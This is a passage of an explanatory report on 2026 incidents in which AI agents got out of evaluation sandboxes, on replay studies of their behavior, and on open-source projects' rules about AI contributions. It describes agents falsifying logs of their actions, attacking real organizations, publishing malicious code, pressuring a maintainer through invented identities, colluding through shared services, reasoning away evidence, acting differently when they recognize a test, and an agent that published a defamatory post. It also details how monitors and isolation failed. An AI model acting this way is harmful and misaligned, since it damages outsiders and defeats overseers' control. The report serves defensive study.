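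The record of what happened has gaps. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All were small, obvious trials, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, a record is weaker evidence if the agent can alter the software that produces it.

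The outside review also had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. METR (2026) says the broader data that OpenAI provided in later visits greatly strengthened the report. The reviewers had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and caught it making mistakes.

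Their participation figures are probably about the right size. They sampled 100 messages, tried to trace each to its sender, and concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Their account of motives depends more on which examples the AI chose and how it summarized them.

### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. All six runs took place in environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests.

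Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques against their targets and did not have to break through a barrier first.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognized in every run that the system was real, and continued |
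| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour | Considered the possibility early on, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic cautions that three incidents in three different tests can't show that newer models behave better. The research model had also broken in before it stopped.

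The prompt made things worse. It told the models that they had no internet access, whereas Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was an instruction. Because the statement was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as simulated parts of the test. The same wording would have been harmless in a properly sealed environment. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if someone has configured the network wrongly.

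In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case that the first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The same partner had built the environment in all four cases, so a company that checks only its own sandboxes can overlook the weakest one its agents use.

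The six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those in the first search. This low rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can reach them, because the search included runs in which the model may never have had a working connection. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would have been a poor way to find such cases.

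Scientific American reported that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

In October, Anthropic extended its disclosures beyond hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the new cases into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
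- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It evaded limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the hacking tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

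These milder cases are closer to Tidewell's situation than the attack on Hugging Face is. An agent that looks for a way around a paywall or login resembles the agent at PocketOS. Anthropic's suspension covers only evaluations, so employees who give Claude web access for ordinary work need some other protection.

### A connection opened on purpose

AISI knowingly let its agents use the internet during a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and that agents needed to download tools. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations.

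Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these came from 9 of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, however, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

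That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

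On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, three days after the activity began. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as the tests ran.

The maintainer was judging one proposal from strangers when he or she refused it. The paid testers in the experiment, who let most dangerous commands through, were supervising an agent they were using and had many routine prompts to answer. People may well be better at the maintainer's task, which could explain the different results, but a single refusal can't establish how often they succeed at it.

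AISI offers several explanations for the agents' behavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. But in some runs an agent went beyond the task even though it had what it needed for the intended solution.

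AISI also gave the agents access to the whole internet, although they needed it only to download tools. A list of approved sites would have been narrower, but it might not have stopped the main attack, because it would probably have included GitHub, where the agents approached the maintainer. As with the leak in Cowork, restricting which sites the agents could reach would not have been enough. AISI would also have had to block them from opening accounts or posting.

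### Agents separated from people but not from each other

OpenAI's containers and AISI's virtual machines were better at keeping agents away from staff systems than at keeping them away from one another. Agents at OpenAI made contact through the package server, while those at AISI used GitHub, a public website. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Strong isolation on AISI's own computers did not prevent this because GitHub was outside them.

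More agents may get past a boundary if they can communicate with each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, 1.2 of them get out on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out and the rest can follow, so the average could rise to about 840.

The agents at OpenAI shared discoveries and also cooperated in other ways. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that assigned work to hundreds of others, and some that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing because the results would help the group. The reviewers think that agents of similar ability working alone couldn't have reached several of these results.

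Contact with each other also seems to have changed what agents were willing to do. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they wanted to help their peers. A risk estimate based on single agents would miss this.

Some communication between agents is useful, and OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official tool, whose use the company can log and restrict. On the message board, agents with unrelated tasks communicated through a service intended for something else.

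At Tidewell, ten agents might each repair a bug in a separate virtual machine but still share a package server and a single password for both that server and the code repository. If a planted ticket misled one agent, that agent could leave instructions where the other nine would read them. Tidewell could give each agent its own credential, let agents download packages but not store anything on the server, and clear temporary data between tasks. Separate credentials would also make it easier to trace actions in the server's log to individual agents. These measures would remove the easy ways for agents to signal each other, though covert channels can survive in any shared resource.

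Keeping agents separate would require duplicate downloads and storage. Redwood Research had suggested that cheap AI labor would instead push companies toward running many agents in one environment. The OpenAI case is a reason to weigh the security risks before making that change, because a shared service was enough to connect the agents even though they didn't share a computer.

### How the laboratories changed isolation and monitoring

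OpenAI now uses technical controls to block its riskiest workloads from the internet, including indirect access through other services. Workflows that need web access can use only a cached form of it. The workloads' code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another, independent set around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. This last change is the most relevant, because a second set of network controls would have helped little if both sets had allowed access to the same package server.

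*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and now asks outside testers to follow a common set of practices. Under these practices, the only connection out of a test should by default lead to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before the main test, they should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

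AISI is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI and Anthropic also call for checks that a task has a legitimate solution. These checks may help because the OpenAI and AISI cases suggest that agents are more likely to probe their environment when their task is impossible.

Monitoring needed as much work as isolation, judging by how long each organization took to notice.

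| Case | First outside activity | Noticed | What drew attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, after the server was rebuilt | July 8 | July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Staff collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | General monitoring of outgoing data |

Before these incidents, Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests ended. It has since built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is introducing live monitoring that can also flag or block actions.

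OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need to show that the alert was false to continue it. This is the same idea as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. An hour would also have been quick enough to interrupt the break-in at Hugging Face, which took most of a day to spread, but not to stop a quick data leak.

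All of these accounts come from the organizations that made the changes. Anthropic searched recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, which is encouraging. However, it also found that models had used several errors people made when configuring the sandbox. None of these errors led to damage outside it.

### Did separation fail, or was it never complete?

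Gaps in the zones and too little supervision clearly explain the Anthropic, Meta and AISI incidents better than the idea that zones can't hold capable agents, because none of these agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. That is little evidence of how strong the machine was, since an agent that can already reach the internet has less reason to try to break out.

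In the OpenAI case, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on July 9 and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got out through the package server, which was an exception to those controls. This supports the view that the separation was incomplete.

But the agents got through that exception by finding flaws that neither OpenAI nor the product's developer knew about. After OpenAI repaired the server and removed the shared credential, agents got out again within about a day of the tests resuming. Every useful zone needs some exception, and after a breach somebody can always name a control that was missing. If "incomplete" covers every flaw an agent might discover, no real zone is complete, and the second reading becomes the same as the first.

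An ordinary review could have caught the writable server, the common password and the decision to continue on June 27, but not the unknown flaws. The only defense against unknown flaws is to assume that one layer will fail and to have another behind it, along with someone ready to stop the test. OpenAI had too little of either in July. Its experience shows that a single shared service is a poor barrier against agents that attack it persistently, but it isn't evidence about the layered design that OpenAI is building now.

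Experts also disagree about the models' role in these incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, puts more weight on agents from several developers having chosen routes nobody had authorized, even though those developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

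Anthropic's view moved toward Hobbhahn's. In July it considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). By the end of August it blamed both. Anthropic identified two recurring problems in its September assessment: Claude tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Mythos 5's malicious package worried Anthropic most.

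An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that training contributes to this behavior. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, whereas it had behaved much better before this training. Better training would reduce the number of agents that test a boundary, but a boundary would still be necessary, because Anthropic had spent months before the incidents trying to clean up such environments and some still got through.

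All these cases involved reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary products would do the same. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, this tendency fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it reported in July.

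Neither company has published an outside check of those claims, and filters designed to stop hacking may not stop an agent from submitting a form or working around a fee. Tidewell's agents would have the commercial safeguards and a task that usually has a solution, so each run should be much less dangerous than an ExploitGym run. But if an agent started probing the package server, Tidewell would need someone who could recognize the alert and had the authority to stop the work.

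## Whether sealed tests predict behavior in real use

An AISI test agent pressured an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. A fully closed test environment would have protected the maintainer, but AISI wouldn't have learned that the agent would do this, because there would have been no maintainer to pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of such severe misbehavior. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

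Tidewell's sealed environment has the same weakness. The agent sees made-up records and no chat, so a month of clean results wouldn't show what it would do if it found an engineer's password in a chat message. The agent might also recognize the environment as a test and behave differently.

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

UK AISI and Anthropic each put models back into the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer's project, and published their results on the same day in October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

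AISI's method relies on a routine feature of long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and used it as follows:

1. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the summary used for real people and systems, with neutral ones.
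2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access invented the result of each command, so nothing the model did reached anyone.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

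Each model went through 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225. Across ten models, the model continued the attack or only prepared for one in 42% of the replays.

Sixteen clarifying facts about the target made no visible difference to what Mythos 5 did. It continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

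Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. In the main comparison of seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The gap depends partly on the question, and was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a company can't find out what an agent will do by describing a situation and asking the agent.

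Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, but human developers who use AI assistants keep such files too. It also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

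Anthropic's replays show that intervening before an attack works better than intervening during it. According to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had inserted notes about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning. After starting, it stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real and the approach was wrong. This may explain why AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since they came when the agent was about to submit its code. Tidewell should therefore state an agent's limits at the start of a task instead of relying on a correction halfway through.

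Replays can also show that good behavior was partly luck. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the transcript of that run.

### Claims and instructions in prompts

The prompts in Anthropic's incidents falsely stated that the models had no internet access, instead of instructing them not to use it. An agent instructed not to use the internet knows to leave an open connection alone, but one told that it has no access has to work out whether the prompt is wrong or the internet it finds is fake.

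Even an unbiased agent could get this wrong at first. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is 99% sure the prompt is true. It then finds a convincing website, of a kind that a simulation would produce only 5% of the time but the real internet always would. The probability that the website is simulated is now

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) = 83%.

A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength lowers this to 20%, and a third lowers it to about 1%. The false claim can therefore explain an early mistake, but it does not explain well an attack that continues through many hours of evidence. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

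To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual command results from the incident without the earlier text. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. But they presumably hadn't read the false claim either, so either bias or the false claim could explain the difference. The resampling experiments are stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

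A false claim also makes an agent's behavior harder for people to interpret. If an agent writes "this is a simulation" and then attacks a real company, it may be confused or making an excuse. In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models said they believed. By September, it thought it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. If the prompt had forbidden internet use, investigators could have called the behavior a violation without determining what the model believed.

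However, Mythos 5 also treated real people as simulated in AISI's test, where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the false claim can't be the whole cause. Agents also don't always follow instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of AISI's prompts mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. In 7 of 10 such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack through the forbidden route.

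Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, apparently assuming it had permission. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic now wants every test prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, which none of the prompts in its own incidents did. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers not to rely on prompts alone.

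### How often models recognize a test

In its replays, AISI falsely tells a model inside a simulation that its target is real. A model that says the maintainer is simulated is therefore right, even if its reasons are bad. GPT-6 Astra reasoned this way so often that the researchers left it out of their main replay results.

The researchers did include it in a larger test of 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and another AI model simulated the whole environment. They counted how often the tested model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fake.

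| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

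A model that recognizes a test may attack more or less than it would in real use. If it thinks its targets are fake, it may attack more freely, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats these attacks as unsanctioned, because the task didn't permit them even inside a simulation.

A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the measured attack rate too low. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked afterwards, however, 45% of its answers at least partly identified the test's purpose. Newer Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test much more often and attacked much less.

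Suppose an agent recognizes 80 of 100 tests and behaves well in all of them, but does harm in 2 of the other 20. The measured rate of harm would be 2%, but the rate in ordinary work, where nothing looks like a test, could be 10%.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the newer models' improvement is real. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better training, because the models also recognized tests more often. Anthropic gives training more credit. It found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. This is decent evidence that training helps, but the test measured reasoning rather than attacks, so AISI's caution about the near-zero attack rates seems justified.

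Counting what models write probably misses some recognition. Failure First, which summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a rate of about 29% for awareness of evaluation that the model didn't put into words. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

Models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports that 0.76% of the company's internal traffic included reasoning about being in a simulation. If that rate applied to Tidewell's 1,000 tasks a week, agents would consider the possibility in about eight of them. AISI therefore advises testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model has said its environment is simulated.

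### Rates and rankings

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as those Mythos 5 met when it tried to open an account. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where the obstacles are smaller. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

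AISI's original runs on the real internet provide a rough check of the simulation. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 21% of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. In the simulation, their attempted delivery rates were 60% and 7%. The two tests ranked the models in the same order, but the simulated rates were two to three times as high. Starting each simulation after a series of failures may explain some of the gap. The real runs also counted a wider range of actions.

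Two simulations can disagree even more. In Anthropic's replica of the incident in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious package, the rate of severely harmful actions was about 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for both of the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both tests, so simulations look more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will cause harm. Tidewell therefore shouldn't estimate its number of harmful actions by multiplying a laboratory rate by its 1,000 weekly tasks.

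These tests also ran without hacking filters. The organizations that Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work receive it without those filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the tests match their use more closely than that of ordinary customers.

Hacking exercises are also a poor match for office work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, came closer to Tidewell's situation by testing four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage of research. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

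### Ways to make a contained test realistic

**Simulated services** let the agent act without affecting anyone. AISI's simulator can imitate a code host, a maintainer and a skeptical reviewer, and researchers can change one detail and run the scene hundreds of times. Its weakness is that the invented internet has to stay consistent over many steps. In one run, Opus 5 considered checking a website's security certificate mathematically, a test that made-up text would probably fail. Running real software on a private network would avoid such errors, but the people in it would still be simulated.

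**Recorded websites** keep the text, links and messiness of real pages. OpenAI now gives some of its workloads a stored copy of the web for security reasons. Tidewell could give its agent a stored copy of last autumn's tickets and chat messages, with patients' names removed. The agent could then find the support worker's remark about old time-zone formats, which the sealed environment leaves out. But it couldn't ask the support worker a question, open an account on a recorded site or get a reply to an email. Recordings can therefore show what an agent looks for, but little about how it treats people.

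**Narrow internet access with live monitoring** keeps real services and real people's replies in the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that AISI's open-internet test was "good science and reasonable practice", but that monitoring built for the purpose should have been running from the start. By October, AISI had tightened its internet controls and introduced such monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its testing. Anthropic wants outside testers of unreleased models to have internet access only if they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

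This remedy somewhat reduces safety, since a monitor that reacts a minute late can't undo an email the agent has already sent. It also loses information, because once a run is stopped, testers can't see what the agent would have done next. AISI's replay method could recover some of that information. Testers could stop the real run at the first forbidden step and continue it from a summary inside a simulation.

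**Gradual release into real work** is the most realistic option because the tools, data and colleagues are real. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most concerning behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that tests before release are still necessary but that control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring.

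When an organization introduces an agent to real work in stages, the first failures affect real systems, so the early stages need narrow permissions and a quick way to withdraw them. But these restrictions also make the work less realistic, and an agent that behaves well with access to one test clinic may behave differently with access to all clinics.

Gradual release is also slow to reveal rare failures. To be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, Tidewell would need about 30,000 comparable tasks in a row without one. That would take 30 weeks at full volume, or nearly six years at 100 tasks a week. Long before then, the company would probably have switched to a newer model and would have to start counting again.

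## Rules that reserve spaces for people or for agents

Tidewell can't wait six years for a reliable failure rate, so it has to write rules for its agents on incomplete evidence. Open-source software projects are in the same position and write their rules in public. They publish their code, accept changes from strangers and rely on maintainers, often volunteers, to review those changes. A written rule is good evidence of what an institution chose, but there is much less evidence on whether people follow it or whether it does any good.

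### Projects that keep AI out

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found rules on AI contributions in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand.

| What the rule covers | Forbids AI | Permits or encourages AI | Gives no rule |
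| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 14.9% | 83.3% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 27.8% | 14.6% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 14.6% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

Only 15 policies, including those of the programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp, ban AI from every kind of contribution. Projects are more protective of conversation than of code. The database project DuckDB, for instance, expects people to write their own comments and may hide any that look AI-written. At Tidewell, a similar rule would let agents into the repository but keep them out of the chat system, so they would never see the support worker's remark about old time-zone formats.

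Most of the permissive policies attach conditions. Two thirds of all 281 policies require a person to be closely involved, for example by testing the change and being able to explain it. Some projects welcome AI assistance but refuse agents that work unsupervised.

A major reason for these rules is to save reviewers' time. Robles and German (2026) point out in *You can contribute if you* that preparing a contribution used to take real effort, which limited the number of submissions and showed maintainers that the sender was serious. AI removes most of that effort, but reviewing takes as long as before. The project Kyverno adopted its policy after a maintainer reported 20 pull requests in 15 minutes, according to CNCF's *sustaining open source in the age of generative ai* (2026). In *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 86 organizations and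 found that complete bans cluster among low-level system projects, where reviewers' time is scarcest.

The average burden across many projects looks smaller than these stories suggest. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that 294 projects received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than they would have without AI. That is about 520 extra a week in total, or fewer than two per project, though maintainers also merged a smaller share of the pull requests they received. The estimate depends on a statistical model of 2025 without AI, and a few projects may have been overwhelmed even if the average increase was small.

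Another reason for the bans is to preserve work that people can learn from. Many projects set aside easy problems so that newcomers can learn on them and perhaps become maintainers. The scientific software project silx forbids AI on these problems because their value, according to silx's *Policy on generative AI*, "is for a human to learn by doing". Even if an agent solved one correctly, newcomers would have one fewer problem to learn on.

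### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an AI agent tested such a rule at Matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement in response to an open issue. Willison (2026) notes that the issue was labeled "Good first issue", which the project uses for problems meant for newcomers.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a person who could show that they understood any new code. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. The agent later apologized.

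The agent's operator came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They had set up the agent with OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine and given it its own accounts. When it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without consulting them. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which Shambaugh counts as evidence for the first explanation. But nobody has verified the operator's story, and the only activity records come from GitHub.

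The operator's virtual machine was meant to protect the operator's personal data. It did not protect Shambaugh or anyone else from harm, because the agent could still publish anything under its own accounts. An organization can make the same mistake if it considers only what an agent could do to the organization's own systems.

Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the project, much as the maintainer in AISI's test refused an agent's malicious code. But a project controls only its own repository and discussion pages. Only the operator could have stopped the agent, and they left it running for six days after the post. Shambaugh wants a way to trace agents to the people who run them.

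Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists using AI agents to open issues, submit code or post comments as unacceptable. Contributors may still use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their writing.

### Enforcement without reliable detection

A rule against unsupervised agents is easy to apply when an agent identifies itself, but much harder when a person pastes in an agent's code under their own name.

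*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which of five coding agents submitted a pull request. It scored 97.2% on a measure that counts both missed cases and false matches. But all 33,580 pull requests in the study came from agents, so the score doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent. The study leaves deliberate disguise, and agent code that people submit as their own, to future work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found a substantial share of agent activity that earlier surveys, based on agents' files or pull requests, had missed.

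Even a good detector would flag many innocent people's work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contributions break a ban, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the forbidden contributions and 95% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 95 forbidden contributions and 45 of the 900 legitimate ones, so about a third of the flagged contributions would be legitimate.

Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied call for contributors to disclose their use of AI, but projects differ on how to do it. RustPython asks for a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents commonly add. The Requests project tells contributors to remove AI co-author labels. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a contributor didn't use AI, and contributors who disclose AI use to a project that bans it have their work rejected.

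Other projects use rules they can apply without knowing who wrote the code. Kilo Code tells contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time. Vitest labels suspicious submissions "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a person responds. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires first-time contributors to ask for someone to vouch for them and automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Contributors must write the request in their own words. Ghostty can't verify that they do, but its reviewers no longer receive a flood of submissions from unknown accounts.

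Some rules depend entirely on cooperation. The contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, instructs unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, this instruction works only if the agent obeys it. SciActive (2026) offers projects a ready-made human-only policy and a "Seal of Human Authorship", which projects award themselves. The seal records a commitment but does not prove that people wrote the code.

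Hora and colleagues cite research from before these policies existed, which found that most projects departed from their own written contribution process. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study that linked explicit AI policies to more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, because projects that write them may already have had more attentive maintainers. Hora and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether the countermeasures reduce bad contributions without driving away good contributors.

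A company can enforce these rules more easily than an open-source project can, because it issues the accounts. Tidewell can stop an agent's account from posting in chat, but it can't reliably stop an engineer from pasting an agent's words there. Its rules will therefore be easier to enforce if they cover accounts and actions instead of authorship.

### Actions reserved for people

Tidewell could let agents do most of the repair and still keep four actions for its staff.

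| Action | Why a person should do it | How Tidewell could enforce this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a release | A bad release reaches every clinic | The release program requires an engineer's physical security key |
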